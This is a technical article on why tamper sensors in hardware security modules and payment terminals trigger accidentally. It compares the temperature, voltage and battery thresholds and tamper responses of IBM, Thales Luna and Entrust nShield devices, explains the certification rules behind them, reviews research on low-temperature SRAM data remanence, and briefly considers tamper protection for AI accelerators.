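# Accidental triggering of tamper sensors by temperature, vibration, power loss and battery depletion

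## What tamper sensors protect and why harmless events set them off

A tamper sensor in a secure electronic device measures a physical quantity, such as temperature, supply voltage or the resistance of a wire, to detect attempts to open or disturb the device. When a reading leaves its permitted range, the device erases its secrets, stops working, or does both. Heat, cold, knocks, power faults and flat batteries can push the same readings out of range. An accidental trigger is a tamper response to a harmless cause of this kind.

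Most experience with accidental triggers comes from hardware security modules (HSMs) and payment terminals. An HSM is a dedicated device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them to encrypt, decrypt or sign data sent by an application. It returns the result but never the key. A payment terminal is a card reader with a keypad or screen, and it holds secret keys for protecting PINs and card data. In a card payment, the terminal encrypts the PIN at the shop counter, and HSMs at banks and processors then handle it. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security standards for the card brands, also lists card verification, card production and cash-machine traffic among the jobs of payment HSMs in its *Payment Card Industry PTS HSM Security Requirements* (2012).

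In both devices, the keys matter more than the hardware. Anyone who copies a PIN-encrypting key can decrypt the PINs it protects, and the theft may go unnoticed because the original key stays in place and the device keeps working. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022) defines sensitive data for terminals to include PINs, all secret keying material, design characteristics and status information.

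### Evidence and response

Designers protect such secrets in two main ways. A tamper-evident device shows traces of interference that a later inspection can find, such as a torn seal, a scratched coating or a cracked case. A tamper-responsive device detects interference and acts at once, usually by erasing keys or shutting down. False alarms do little harm with tamper evidence, because a person looks at the mark and decides what it means. But somebody has to look, and by then the key may be gone. The PCI Security Standards Council notes that merchants and cardholders have no training in spotting tamper evidence and that trained inspectors will seldom visit, so any evidence on a terminal has to be very strong. The council also warns, "Virtually any physical barrier can be defeated with sufficient time and effort." Barriers delay an attacker, which gives a tamper-responsive device time to erase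 its secrets.

A device usually responds to tampering with zeroization, the deliberate erasure of its keys and other secrets. How fast it can erase the keys depends on where they are stored. Flash memory and disks keep their contents without power, so an attacker could cut the power first and then take their time opening the device. Many secure devices therefore store their keys in battery-backed memory, which keeps its contents only while it has main or battery power. A tamper circuit can clear this memory by cutting its power, without help from the main processor, but a dead battery also clears it.

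IBM's *PCI Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC 4801, CCIN 4758)* describes an older HSM on a plug-in card (PCI here refers to the slot, not to payment cards). Four lithium batteries, wired in parallel, power its protected memory. The card leaves the factory with a device key in that memory, a secret the device uses to prove that it is genuine and untampered. Once the customer's software has initialised the card, the memory also holds the customer's own keys and access controls. IBM warns that any loss of power erases all of this data, and the instructions for changing the batteries include a temporary battery tray to keep the memory powered during the swap.

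Losing the device key is more serious than losing the customer's keys. A customer with a backup can reload their own keys but has no copy of the device key, which the manufacturer installed and certified. Without that key, the hardware cannot prove its identity, even if it is undamaged.

A tamper mesh often surrounds the device's memory and processor. It is a wrapping of fine conductors, and a break or short in them indicates penetration. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Lee, Smid and Snouffer, 2001), the US federal standard known as FIPS 140-2, gives as examples a flexible printed circuit with a winding pattern of conductors, a wire-wound package and a brittle circuit that cracks under attack. At the standard's highest level, such an envelope must detect cutting, drilling, milling, grinding and dissolving, and its circuitry must keep operating as long as the device contains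 unencrypted keys. This last requirement leads to many accidental triggers because the sensors stay live while a device with keys inside is stored or shipped.

### Why designers monitor temperature and voltage

A mesh detects a drill but not an attacker who leaves the case shut and changes the conditions around it. Chip makers guarantee correct behaviour only within a certain range of temperature and voltage. Lee and colleagues write that "deliberate or accidental excursions" outside that range can cause erratic operation or failure, either of which can compromise security. A circuit that skips a check or returns a wrong result may disclose something it would normally keep secret.

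Cold is a second concern because battery-backed memory protects a key only if the key disappears when the power does, and memory cells can hold their contents for longer at low temperatures. If a device became very cold before it erased anything, erasure might not work as its designers had assumed. Temperature and voltage sensors therefore protect the device's other defences as well as its keys. Under FIPS 140-1, the first edition of the federal standard, IBM's card had to detect attacks through temperature, radiation and voltage in addition to physical penetration.

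### One reading, many causes

All of these sensors measure physical quantities, so a harmless event can produce the same reading as an attack. A thermometer on a circuit board gives the same reading whether a thief has chilled the device or a courier has left it overnight in a freezing van. A broken mesh conductor is an open circuit whether a drill cut it or the terminal fell off a counter. An attack can lower the supply voltage, and so can a neighbouring machine starting up.

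EFTPOS Central's *What Does It Mean When an EFTPOS Terminal Has “Tampered”?* (2026), a customer guide from a New Zealand terminal provider, states that a terminal cannot distinguish an attack from an accident or a hardware fault, so its designers have it take the safest option every time. The company answers "Not usually" to the question of whether a tamper message means that someone tried to break in. It lists other causes: drops and impacts, pressure on the casing, extreme environments and the failure of a component in the monitoring system itself. The guide gives no counts, and a provider has some interest in reassuring its customers, so it is weak evidence of how frequent each cause is. It is better evidence that accidental triggers are common enough in the trade to need a standard explanation.

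Designing a device to ignore harmless events is risky because an attacker can imitate them. If the firmware ignored slow falls in temperature because vans cool slowly in winter, an attacker could cool the device slowly without triggering a response. Waiting for more readings before acting also gives an attacker more time to steal the keys. A device can still make some distinction between accidents and attacks, for example by combining several sensors or giving mild readings a mild response, but each allowance for accidents also gives an attacker some leeway.

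It can make sense to assume an attack even when attacks are rare. Let *p* be the probability that a given alarm comes from a real attack, *L* the loss if the attacker gets the keys, and *C* the cost of erasing them for nothing. A policy of always erasing costs about (1 − *p*) × *C* per alarm. A policy of never erasing costs about *p* × *L*. Erasing is the cheaper policy whenever

*L* / *C* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

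If one alarm in a hundred is an attack, erasing the keys at every alarm is worthwhile only if their theft would cost more than 99 times as much as a needless erasure. This is probably true of a shop terminal, because replacing it costs little compared with the losses from a series of stolen PINs. Erasure is harder to justify when the hardware is more expensive or harder to replace, or when one harmless event sets off many devices together. The calculation also leaves out intermediate responses, such as pausing the device without erasing its keys.

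### What the standards require

Two families of rules govern most of this equipment, and an accidental trigger does not count as a security failure under either. The first is the FIPS 140 series, which the United States and Canada use to validate cryptographic modules (the standard's term, which includes HSMs) at four levels of increasing strength. The series offers two ways to handle temperature and voltage. With environmental failure protection (EFP), circuits in the module continuously measure both and respond when either leaves the normal operating range. With environmental failure testing (EFT), the manufacturer shows by analysis, simulation and testing that extreme conditions will not compromise the module, which then needs no such sensors.

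FIPS 140-2 requires either environmental failure protection or environmental failure testing at Level 4, and neither at Levels 1 to 3. Testing must cover temperatures from −100 °C to +200 °C, along with abnormal and reversed voltages. Under the protection option, circuitry must either shut the module down or immediately zeroize its unencrypted secret keys when temperature or voltage leaves the normal range. This applies to fluctuations "accidental or induced", so harmless causes must also trigger a response. A manufacturer can choose shutdown, however, so that an overheated room does not erase the keys. IBM's modules respond to some events with a recoverable reset and to others with permanent erasure.

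From Level 3 upwards, FIPS 140-2 requires a module to zeroize immediately, not shut down instead, when somebody opens a door or removes a cover. At Level 4, the same rule applies when anything penetrates the envelope.

FIPS 140-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), replaces the earlier standard and takes its technical requirements, including the rules for each level, from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790:2012. According to AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a chipmaker's guide for firms seeking validation, the new rules move the choice between EFP and EFT down to Level 3. At Level 4 they make EFP compulsory and add protection against fault induction, the deliberate provoking of errors in a circuit. *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements* (2020), from the security-testing firm atsec, describes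 the same changes.

| Level | Enclosure | Temperature and voltage in FIPS 140-2 | Temperature and voltage in FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | No requirement | No requirement |
| 2 | Tamper evidence | No requirement | No requirement |
| 3 | Strong or hard enclosure, with tamper response at covers and doors | No requirement | EFP or EFT |
| 4 | Tamper detection and response around the whole module | EFP or EFT | EFP, with protection against fault induction |

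Under the old standard, a manufacturer could reach Level 4 by testing alone and leave out the environmental sensors. Under the new one, every Level 4 module has live sensors that a cooling fault or voltage dip can set off. Erasure also has heavier consequences at Level 4. atsec reports that zeroizing all security parameters must return the module to its factory state, whereas at Level 1 an operator may erase unprotected parameters by hand. The third edition of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), came out in February 2025, but FIPS 140-3 names the 2012 edition as its basis.

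The second family is the payment industry's PCI PTS (PIN Transaction Security) rules, which are not divided into four levels. Version 6.1 of the terminal rules requires that tamper detection make a terminal "immediately inoperable" and erase its sensitive data automatically and at once. The attacks covered include drills, lasers, solvents, opened covers and probes through ventilation openings. Under a separate requirement, temperatures or voltages outside the stated operating range must not compromise the device's security. The manufacturer decides whether the terminal meets this requirement by erasing its data, shutting down or withstanding the conditions.

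The 2012 HSM rules contain the same two requirements and add that an HSM must fail securely if its keys become invalid through tampering or a harmless cause, a long absence of power. The rules also let a manufacturer seek approval for controlled environments only, with different physical tests, because an HSM in a guarded room faces fewer attackers than a terminal on a counter. An HSM in a guarded room must still be able to erase its keys. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS HSM Technical FAQs* (2021) rules out passing an HSM that has no active response to penetration, and exempts only keys that play no part in protecting PINs or card data.

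The newest terminal rules are slightly more permissive. Malone (2025), in *Just Published*, announced version 7.0 for the PCI Security Standards Council and listed among its changes some allowance for secret keys that survive a tamper event. The system must use forward secrecy, so that a key stolen today does not decrypt earlier messages, and extracting the key must require destroying the chip that uses it. Version 6 closed to new approvals on 30 June 2026, but the council's *Extension of Expiration of the PCI PTS POI v6 Security Requirements* (2025) keeps existing approvals valid until April 2032, so terminals built to the older rule will be in shops for years.

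These rules set no limit on false alarms. The physical-security clauses of FIPS 140-2 give no maximum rate for them. ISO 13491-1, the international standard for secure devices in retail finance, excludes denial of service from its scope, according to *Financial services*, a summary by the standards reseller iTeh Standards. A device that erased its keys in every heatwave could therefore pass on security grounds. The rules leave reliability to the manufacturer and its customers, and the manufacturer has more reason to avoid a sensor that reacts too slowly, which could lose it the certificate, than one that triggers too easily, which would only lead to a warranty claim.

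### Why the question reaches AI accelerators

An AI accelerator is a chip or board, such as a data-centre GPU, built for training and running AI models. Some proposals for governing AI would have accelerators report their location, so that a government could check that exported chips had not reached a forbidden buyer, or would have them enforce limits on who may use them and for what. Either scheme needs a secret in the chip that its owner cannot extract. To confirm a location, a trusted server could send the chip a challenge, the chip would sign the reply with its device key, and the delay would put an upper bound on the distance between them. An owner who had copied the key could have a different machine in an approved country answer instead. An owner could similarly defeat a usage limit by extracting the key that authenticates the chip's permissions or its reports. These risks have led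 to interest in giving accelerators the protection that HSMs have, in some designs with a tamper-responsive enclosure around the board or server. Accelerators are harder to protect than a bank's HSMs because the suspected attacker is the owner, who has the hardware for years and controls the cooling pumps, power supply and loading dock.

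## How a sensor reading leads to a warning, a lockout or erased keys

A tamper sensor produces a reading, and a separate circuit triggers a response when the reading passes a limit. In a typical temperature sensor, heat changes a small voltage, and a circuit called a comparator switches its output when that voltage crosses a fixed reference. The output can raise a warning on the host (the computer that contains the HSM), hold the HSM's processor in reset so that no program runs, or clear the memory that contains the keys. It can also set a latch, a memory element that keeps a record of the event after the reading returns to normal.

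Designers choose which response each limit triggers, and those choices largely determine how much harm an accidental trigger does. In the same overheated room, one make of HSM may only log the event, another may lock until an administrator intervenes, and a third may become permanently unusable.

Software can also do the comparing, though more slowly. The Luna, an HSM made by the French company Thales, uses both methods. According to Thales' *HSM Alarm Codes*, its firmware checks the battery voltage once an hour, while hardware circuits monitor the more serious limits even if the firmware has halted. In the security policy for its 4769 card, IBM (2023) states that the card's cryptographic firmware plays no part in erasing keys after a tamper event. An attacker who has crashed or replaced that firmware therefore cannot stop the erasure, but no program can first check whether an air-conditioning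 failure, rather than an attack, triggered the sensor.

### IBM: reset at one limit, permanent erasure at the next

IBM divides tamper events on its recent cards into two classes. A soft tamper holds the module in reset while the condition lasts and leaves its secrets intact. A hard tamper erases the secrets and permanently disables the module. IBM (2023) gives the following conditions for each class on the 4767, a plug-in card validated to FIPS 140-2 Level 4.

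| Monitored condition | Soft tamper | Hard tamper |
|---|---|---|
| High temperature | Above 83 ± 2 °C | Above 90 ± 2 °C |
| Low temperature | Below 0 ± 2 °C | Below −38 ± 3 °C |
| High voltage on the 5 V supply | Above 5.89 ± 0.05 V | Above 6.28 ± 0.01 V |
| Low voltage on the 5 V supply | Below 4.76 ± 0.01 V | None |
| High voltage on the 3.3 V supply or battery | None | Above 4.2 ± 0.2 V |
| Low battery voltage | None | Below 2.4 ± 0.1 V |
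| Tamper mesh | None | Open or short circuit |
| Tamper controller | None | Attempt to change its software configuration |
| Host computer | System reset | None |

Suppose a module warms gradually in a server with a failed fan. At 70 °C it runs normally. At 87 °C it is in reset with its secrets intact, because every module built to this specification resets by 85 °C and none erases anything below 88 °C. If the module then cools, it can restart, run its self-tests and continue with the same keys. At 93 °C it has permanently erased its secrets, because that temperature is past the hard limit even allowing for tolerance.

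Between those temperatures, the outcome depends on the individual card. At 89 °C, one card may be held in reset with its keys intact while another has already erased its own. The two limits are nominally 7 °C apart, but the tolerances allow a gap of anywhere from 3 to 11 °C. If the temperature rose by one degree a minute, operators would have three to eleven minutes after the reset to save the keys. They may have slightly longer, because a halted processor gives off less heat.

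A card in storage has no such grace period. Its processor is already off, so a reset would change nothing, but the battery keeps the tamper circuits running. IBM labels the hard temperature limits as shipping and storage limits. It also lists an excessive rate of temperature change as a cause of hard tampers but gives no figure. A sudden change could therefore cause a card to erase its keys even within both temperature limits.

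Voltage faults follow a similar pattern. A slow upward drift on the 5 V supply crosses the soft limit and resets the module before it reaches the hard limit, but a fast spike can pass both almost at once. Low voltage on that supply causes only a reset, and battery-backed memory keeps the secrets if main power fails. The battery has no soft limit. IBM's policy provides a low-battery warning, and permanent erasure follows if nobody acts on it.

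An ordinary reset command from the host also counts as a soft tamper, so a soft tamper is not evidence of an attack. Removing the card from its slot produces only a warning. IBM recommends that administrators look up the type of event the module reports and compare it with other logs. The first sign of a hard tamper may be a card that fails to start.

FIPS 140-2 accepts either shutdown or erasure for temperature and voltage faults, so IBM could choose shutdown for moderate faults and erasure for extreme ones. The cold limit plausibly guards against memory keeping its contents when chilled. The erasing circuit may also become unreliable at either extreme, which would be a reason to use it while it still works. IBM's hardness tests on the 4769 enclosure fit this approach. IBM ran them at −42 °C and 93 °C, just beyond the temperatures at which every card should have erased its keys, so an attacker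 who froze the case to make it brittle would pass the erasure limit first.

### What a hard tamper destroys

On the 4767, the tamper circuit clears the battery-backed memory in less than a millisecond, partly because it has little to erase. The card stores its private device key in flash memory, encrypted under a separate 256-bit key. IBM also provides a command that deliberately triggers the tamper response. According to the policy, the card responds to this command by destroying the 256-bit key and does not separately erase the device key. The device key is then unusable because nothing can decrypt it. The card also cannot finish starting up without the secrets in battery-backed memory, so new software will not repair it.

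The newer 4769 has the same temperature and voltage limits but keeps its private device key in the fast-erasing memory itself. IBM says a hard tamper also destroys two other secrets there, the key that encrypts the card's file system and the private key of its operating system. The tamper controller overwrites this memory with zeros or random values. Public keys in flash survive but cannot replace the private ones.

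IBM (2021) warns in the 4769 installation manual that if any sensor triggers "by tampering or accident", the card erases all its protected memory, including the device key, and becomes permanently inoperable. The customer then has to replace the card, even if they can prove that the cause was exposure to cold during shipping.

The customer's own keys may survive outside the card, because the 4769 can export user keys in encrypted form. Authorised administrators can import the wrapping key that protects them. A customer with copies of both should be able to resume work on a replacement card, but the exported files are unreadable without a copy of the wrapping key.

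In IBM's manual for the 4769, the battery is dead at 2.0 V, with a low-battery warning below 2.75 V, but according to IBM's security policy, the card erases its secrets below 2.4 ± 0.1 V. An operator who relied on the 2.0 V figure could lose the card while the battery still seemed usable, so 2.5 V is the safer figure to plan around.

### Thales Luna: locked, with the contents intact

The Luna gives a warning before it resets, and even its hard tampers usually leave the customer's keys recoverable. According to Thales, when a card built to FIPS 140-2 Level 3 has been at 75 °C or more for five minutes, the host receives a high-temperature warning, which clears when the card cools. At 80 °C, the card goes into reset and stays there until the temperature falls. An administrator must then issue a restart command before the firmware will run. IBM describes no such manual step after a soft tamper,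 so a Luna in an unattended room might stay out of service longer than IBM's card after mild overheating.

Above 88 °C, the Luna registers a hard tamper. The card goes into a deeper reset for five seconds, during which the hardware erases all its temporary memory. A battery-powered tamper chip records the time and type of the event and erases stored login data that would otherwise let the HSM resume work unattended. The card then returns to the ordinary reset until it cools below 80 °C. Temperatures below −40 °C, excessive voltage and a failure of the tamper chip's clock also cause a hard tamper.

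Two settings determine what happens next. Thales' *Security in Operation*, part of the manual for the current Luna 7, calls them policies 40 and 48:

- Policy 40, "Decommission on Tamper", is off by default. If the customer turns it on, a tamper event deletes the HSM's partitions (the separate areas that hold each application's keys) and the roles of their users.
- Policy 48, "Do Controlled Tamper Recovery", is on by default. It keeps the HSM locked until its security officer, the senior administrator, has cleared the tamper condition.

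With the default settings, a large temperature or voltage excursion halts the HSM but leaves its contents intact. With both policies on, the event also deletes the security officer's role, so nobody has to log in as that officer to clear the condition. With both off, the HSM only sends a warning and leaves its data accessible. Thales advises against turning both off.

To recover, the administrator looks up the cause, corrects it, clears the tamper condition and resets the HSM if the message includes that instruction. The administrator then checks that no tamper conditions remain. On models that require physical login tokens, the token holders may then have to log in again to reactivate each partition. An accident can therefore stop a service until several people are available, even when it has destroyed no keys. Thales' *Tamper Events* gives the same rules and nearly the same steps for the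 network version of the Luna, an appliance that many servers can share.

The contents survive because the Luna encrypts them in two layers. Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions* explains that a hardware tamper destroys the master tamper key (MTK), which makes the HSM unavailable until it recovers the key at the next reboot. Decommissioning destroys the key encryption key (KEK), which protects nearly everything the HSM stores. The HSM cannot recover the KEK, so the customer has to restore the contents from a backup. If the HSM cannot recover the MTK, the customer needs a new or remanufactured HSM as well as a backup.

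This arrangement makes it easier to recover from an accidental trigger than IBM's does, but it gives weaker protection against theft of the hardware. A hard tamper on an IBM card destroys the secrets. If the HSM can recover the MTK, the information needed to do so must have survived the tamper event, and an attacker who found that information and got past the remaining protections could recover the MTK too.

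The Luna's lenient default does not extend to battery faults. Removing the battery or letting it run down decommissions the HSM whether or not policy 40 is on. Thales associates the KEK with the HSM's real-time clock and its non-volatile memory. The battery probably maintains that storage, in which case no policy setting could preserve the key without the battery. The Luna gives a warning below 2.75 V, and its firmware halts below 2.5 V. Unlike the IBM card, the Luna can return to service with a new battery and a restored backup.

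A tamper event resets the Luna's connection to the host, so at first the host reports only that the link has failed. The cause appears after a reboot, but the usual command shows only the latest event. An administrator might see that someone removed the card and miss the overheating that prompted the removal. A separate diagnostic tool lists every event. The tamper chip can also record an event while the card is in storage, so the administrator may discover it long after the temperature has returned to normal.

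The same Thales alarm guide also describes a harsher alternative ending to the high-temperature case. The boot loader (the program that starts the firmware) erases all the flash memory except its own and reports that the HSM is "permanently tampered". Thales does not name the affected models. This ending may be for a version with stricter protection, since the procedure for the Level 3 card ends with a normal restart. Customers would need to confirm which sequence applies to their hardware before counting on recovery.

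### Entrust nShield: some secrets erased, restart sometimes allowed

The nShield range from Entrust, an American security company, includes two plug-in cards, the Solo XC and the newer nShield 5s. According to Entrust's *Physical Security*, both cards treat abnormal temperature, abnormal voltage and sensor failure as tamper events, but only the Solo XC treats low battery voltage as one. After a tamper event, the card erases all its "non-protected" secrets and enters an error state, in which it accepts no commands. It then flashes a light in a code that shows the cause.

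"Protected" here appears to mean encrypted. Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module*, an earlier security policy for the 5s, applies the label to keys for the card's internal services, which are stored in flash memory encrypted under another key. The card doesn't need to erase these keys separately. It stores the unprotected secrets in flash without encryption. They include the module key, which helps protect the customer's application keys, and the keys the card uses to sign its certificates and audit logs. Application keys are unencrypted only while in use, in working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The card can export them as encrypted files, so they can survive the loss of the card's own secrets.

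It is less certain that overheating erases the unprotected secrets in flash. Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) gives limits of 2 °C and 95 °C for temperature and 8 V and 14.5 V for voltage, and lists "shutdown" as the result at each. The only method of erasure in the policy is a factory reset by an operator. A shutdown would empty the working memory but leave the flash intact, whereas according to the product manual the card erases every unprotected secret. Customers would be wise to plan for erasure, after which administrators have to load the module key again.

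Entrust's advice on recovery is inconsistent too. Under the product manual, staff should examine the HSM and its surroundings and record the event. If they find a harmless cause and the customer's security policy permits it, they may restart the card, but it will register the event again if the fault persists. If they cannot find the cause, they must treat the card as compromised and destroy it or return it for destruction. Entrust's *Morse code error messages* is stricter about the Solo XC and requires destruction or return after any tamper error, with no exception for harmless causes. Its table has separate codes for soft and hard tampers but recommends contacting Entrust's support staff for both. An nShield "soft temperature tamper" is therefore not necessarily as mild as an IBM soft tamper.

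The lights are more useful on the newer 5s than on the Solo XC. After the Morse signal for SOS, the Solo XC flashes letters that stand for the type of fault. Entrust's guide lists the letter T both for an ordinary high temperature, where the remedy is to restart the host and improve the cooling, and for a soft temperature tamper, where it is to contact support. For the 5s, Entrust's *Error codes* lists different patterns for eleven voltages and for the temperatures of three processors. This could help staff tell a failing power supply from a blocked fan, although neither reading proves that the cause was accidental. Turning the power off and on again clears some error states on the 5s but not others.

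Accidental battery loss destroys a working IBM card. The Solo XC instead responds to battery removal only when mains power next returns, because its security processor has to be running to erase the secrets. Entrust warns that if the processor fails to wake, the erasure will never happen. Staff therefore have to look for the low-battery code, which confirms that the card has erased its unprotected secrets. If the code does not appear, they must physically destroy the card, because it may still hold those secrets.

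Entrust also sells the nShield Connect, a network appliance with an nShield card inside and tamper switches under its lid. A tamper event at the case stops the appliance's cryptographic work and returns it to factory settings. If the lid is open, staff must close it and reboot the appliance before it can reset. A required number of administrators must then present their smart cards to restore the keys, so recovering from an accidental trigger takes staff time but may not require new hardware.

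### The responses compared

The table below uses the default settings for the Luna.

| Device and trigger | Response | What is lost | How service returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4767 or 4769, soft tamper | Reset while the condition lasts | No stored secrets | The module restarts after the condition ends |
| IBM 4767 or 4769, hard tamper, including a dead battery | Immediate erasure | Device key and other protected secrets | The customer replaces the card and loads any saved keys |
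| Luna, 75 °C or more | Warning | Nothing | The warning clears as the card cools |
| Luna, outside −2 to 80 °C | Reset until the temperature returns to range | No stored keys | An administrator restarts the HSM |
| Luna, above 88 °C or below −40 °C | Deeper reset, then a lock | Stored login data and temporary memory | The security officer clears the tamper, and users log in again if necessary |
| Luna, battery removed or depleted | Halt and decommissioning | Access to all partitions and their keys | Staff fit a battery, set up the HSM again and restore a backup |
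| nShield Solo XC or 5s, tamper event | Error state and a coded light | Unprotected secrets, according to the product manual | Staff restart the card if they find a harmless cause and the rules permit it; otherwise they destroy or return it |

At 87 °C, an IBM 4767 and a Luna are both in reset, while an nShield 5s is within its published range. At 93 °C, the IBM card has permanently destroyed its device key, and the Luna is under a hard tamper with its contents intact. The nShield 5s, whose limit is 95 °C, may still be running. This comparison is approximate because the sensors sit in different places on each card and Thales and Entrust give no tolerances.

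Certification levels explain only part of the difference. Under FIPS 140-2, the IBM cards meet Level 4 and the Luna described here meets Level 3, while the nShield 5s meets Level 3 of the newer FIPS 140-3. But Level 4 still let IBM choose the response, and IBM's priority was that no secret should survive extreme conditions. Thales lets the customer choose, except when the battery fails. At Entrust, what happens to the card depends partly on whether staff can find an innocent explanation.

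## Heat and cold

An HSM has a lower temperature limit largely because cold memory loses its data slowly, and an upper one because hot circuits make errors. A night in an unheated van can take some devices below the lower limit, and a failed fan can take a working card above the upper one.

### Why cold memory is a risk

Battery-backed key memory is usually static random-access memory (SRAM). The transistors in each cell hold one another in one of two states, a one or a zero, while the cell has power. After the power stops, the charge that represents the bit leaks away through transistors that are nominally off. If a device erases its keys by cutting the power, an attacker who restores power before the charge has gone can still read them.

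Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, in *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, approximate the time available as

*t* ≈ *C* × Δ*V* / *I*

where *t* is the retention time, *C* the capacitance of the cell's storage point, Δ*V* the voltage it can lose before the bit becomes unreadable, and *I* the leakage current. The current varies as exp(−*qV* / *ηkT*), in which *T* is the absolute temperature, *V* the voltage at which the transistor switches on, *q* the charge of an electron, *k* Boltzmann's constant and *η* a factor that depends on the transistor's shape and materials. Cooling the chip lowers *T*, so the leakage falls steeply and the data last longer.

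Engineers knew by the 1980s that cold memory chips keep their data for longer after losing power. According to Skorobogatov (2002), in *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, this effect began at about −20 °C in chips of that decade, and colder chips could keep their data for many seconds or even minutes. Some designers therefore made devices that treated any temperature below −20 °C as tampering and erased their memory at once. Skorobogatov, at the University of Cambridge, wanted to know whether the −20 °C rule still held for newer chips.

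The experiment covered eight SRAM chips from six manufacturers, made between 1987 and 2000. Skorobogatov filled each chip with ones or zeros, removed the power for a set time and counted the bits that survived. In half the tests the chip's supply pin was connected to ground during the wait, and in the other half it was left disconnected. These are the results at room temperature:

| Chip | Year made | Standby current (nA) | Retention, pin grounded | Retention, pin disconnected |
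|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba TC5564 | 1989 | 1 | 3.5 s | 13.1 s |
| Dallas DS2064 | 1999 | 2 | 2.3 s | 12.2 s |
| Samsung K6T0808 | 2000 | 9 | 1.4 s | 4.6 s |
| NEC D4364C-15L | 1987 | 319 | 0.065 s | 0.206 s |
| Hyundai HY6264 | 1996 | 357 | 0.034 s | 0.067 s |
| Hyundai HY62256 | 1998 | 384 | 0.065 s | 0.206 s |
| GoldStar GM76C88 | 1995 | 1,375 | 0.020 s | 0.063 s |
| NEC D4364C-15 | 1987 | 1,697 | 0.012 s | 0.037 s |

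The longest retention times were about 300 times the shortest. Chips that drew little current in standby generally kept their data longest. This is inconvenient for HSM designers, who have good reason to choose low-current memory to extend battery life. Grounding the supply pin cut the retention time by a factor of two to five.

An attacker can find a key without recovering every bit correctly. If 90% of the bits in a 128-bit key are correct, but the attacker doesn't know which 13 are wrong, there are about 2.1 × 10¹⁷ possible keys. Skorobogatov calculated that 10,000 computers, each testing a billion keys a second, could test them all in six hours. If only 80% of the bits are correct, there are about 2.5 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and testing them at the same rate would take about 800,000 years. Skorobogatov therefore considered a key safe only when at least a fifth of the memory cells had lost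 their contents.

By that measure the −20 °C rule failed. Some chips had to be at −50 °C or colder to keep 80% of their data for a minute, while Skorobogatov reports that others did so at room temperature. The room-temperature result is hard to reconcile with the table, where the longest time is 13 seconds, unless the two define retention differently. Skorobogatov's poster on the same research, *Hardware Security*, gives a maximum of 10 hours without specifying the temperature.

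A designer who copied the old threshold could therefore end up with a device that erases its keys in a cold van, but whose memory might still be readable after a power cut in a warm room. Skorobogatov advised testing samples of the memory before building a secure device around it. Retention varied even between versions of the same chip, presumably because manufacturers do not control it, so Skorobogatov also suggested measuring standby current as a quick check on individual chips.

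Hoque and colleagues tested memory inside a microcontroller, a small processor with its memory on the same chip. They stored a picture in it and cut the power for measured intervals. At room temperature the picture began to degrade after about 14 milliseconds and had disappeared by 45. At −25 °C nearly all of it survived for 600 milliseconds. They compared three separate memory chips at room temperature, and the one with the smallest transistors lost its data soonest. Skorobogatov had found the reverse in two Hyundai chips, where the newer one had smaller transistors but drew less power for its size and kept its data longer. A chip's leakage is therefore a better guide than its age to how long it keeps data.

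All of these times matter most when a device erases its keys by removing power. Overwriting the keys destroys them without the need for the charge to leak away. IBM's 4769 card overwrites its protected memory, so its cold limit mainly guards against an attacker who stops the overwriting. The customer bears the risk of an accidental trigger in exchange for this extra protection.

### Upper limits and rapid changes

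Heat increases leakage, so memory loses its data sooner when hot, and warming it gives an attacker no extra time. The upper temperature limit guards against errors in overheated circuits, including those that detect tampering and erase keys.

Some manufacturers build temperature monitoring into a separate security chip, which runs on the battery when main power is off. Analog Devices' *Secure Managers Provide Multifaceted Monitoring to Ensure System Security* describes a family of such chips for card terminals, PIN pads and alarm systems. Each has high and low temperature limits to "counter any intended thermal attack". When a reading passes a limit, the chip immediately erases any key memory it contains, alerts the main processor, and records which sensor responded and when. The record cannot change until someone corrects the cause and resets the chip. Staff could compare the recorded time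 with the air-conditioning log, but the chip would already have erased the keys.

Some general-purpose hardware also treats temperature as a sign of tampering. Documentation from Digi, which makes embedded computer modules, lists temperature monitoring among the tamper events that are on by default. When one is triggered, the module erases a small set of backup registers and resets the board. A customer who bought the module for an industrial controller might not expect a hot cabinet to cause this.

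Some devices also react to the speed of a temperature change. A rate-of-change detector compares successive readings and responds if the difference is too large for the time between them, even when both readings are within the permitted range. As an invented example, suppose a device at 20 °C cools by 30 °C a minute. A fixed limit at −20 °C would trigger after 80 seconds, when the memory was already cold. A detector that took a reading every ten seconds and allowed 5 °C a minute could respond at the next reading, at about 15 °C. However, a rate-of-change detector can also trigger accidentally when someone unpacks a cold device in a warm room, because the device warms quickly.

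Maxim Integrated's *DS3640 DeepCover Security Manager with I2C Interface* (2017), an abridged data sheet, describes a tamper-monitoring chip that registers a tamper event and clears its 1,024 bytes of key memory when either the temperature or its rate of change "exceeds programmed limits". Maxim calls the detector proprietary and gives no rate in degrees per minute. The word "programmed" suggests that each equipment maker sets its own limits, in which case two terminals with the same chip could react differently to the same cold morning.

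Maxim Integrated's *DS3644 DeepCover Security Manager with 1KB Secure Memory and Programmable Tamper Hierarchy* describes a related chip with the same kind of detector. The chip divides its memory into eight banks, and the equipment maker can choose which tamper events clear each bank. A rapid temperature change could therefore erase some keys and spare others. The product page gives no rate threshold, and Maxim releases the full data sheet only under a non-disclosure agreement. IBM gives no figure for the rate limit on its cards either. Owners of such equipment can avoid sudden temperature changes, but they have no published limit to follow.

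### Handling limits and trip points

For the 4769, IBM publishes separate environmental limits for a card that is running, in storage or in transit.

| | Operation | Storage | Shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 5 to 40 °C | 1 to 60 °C | −34 to 60 °C |
| Relative humidity | 8 to 85% | 5 to 80% | 5 to 100% |
| Minimum airflow over the secure module | 300 feet per minute (about 1.5 m/s) | Not applicable | Not applicable |

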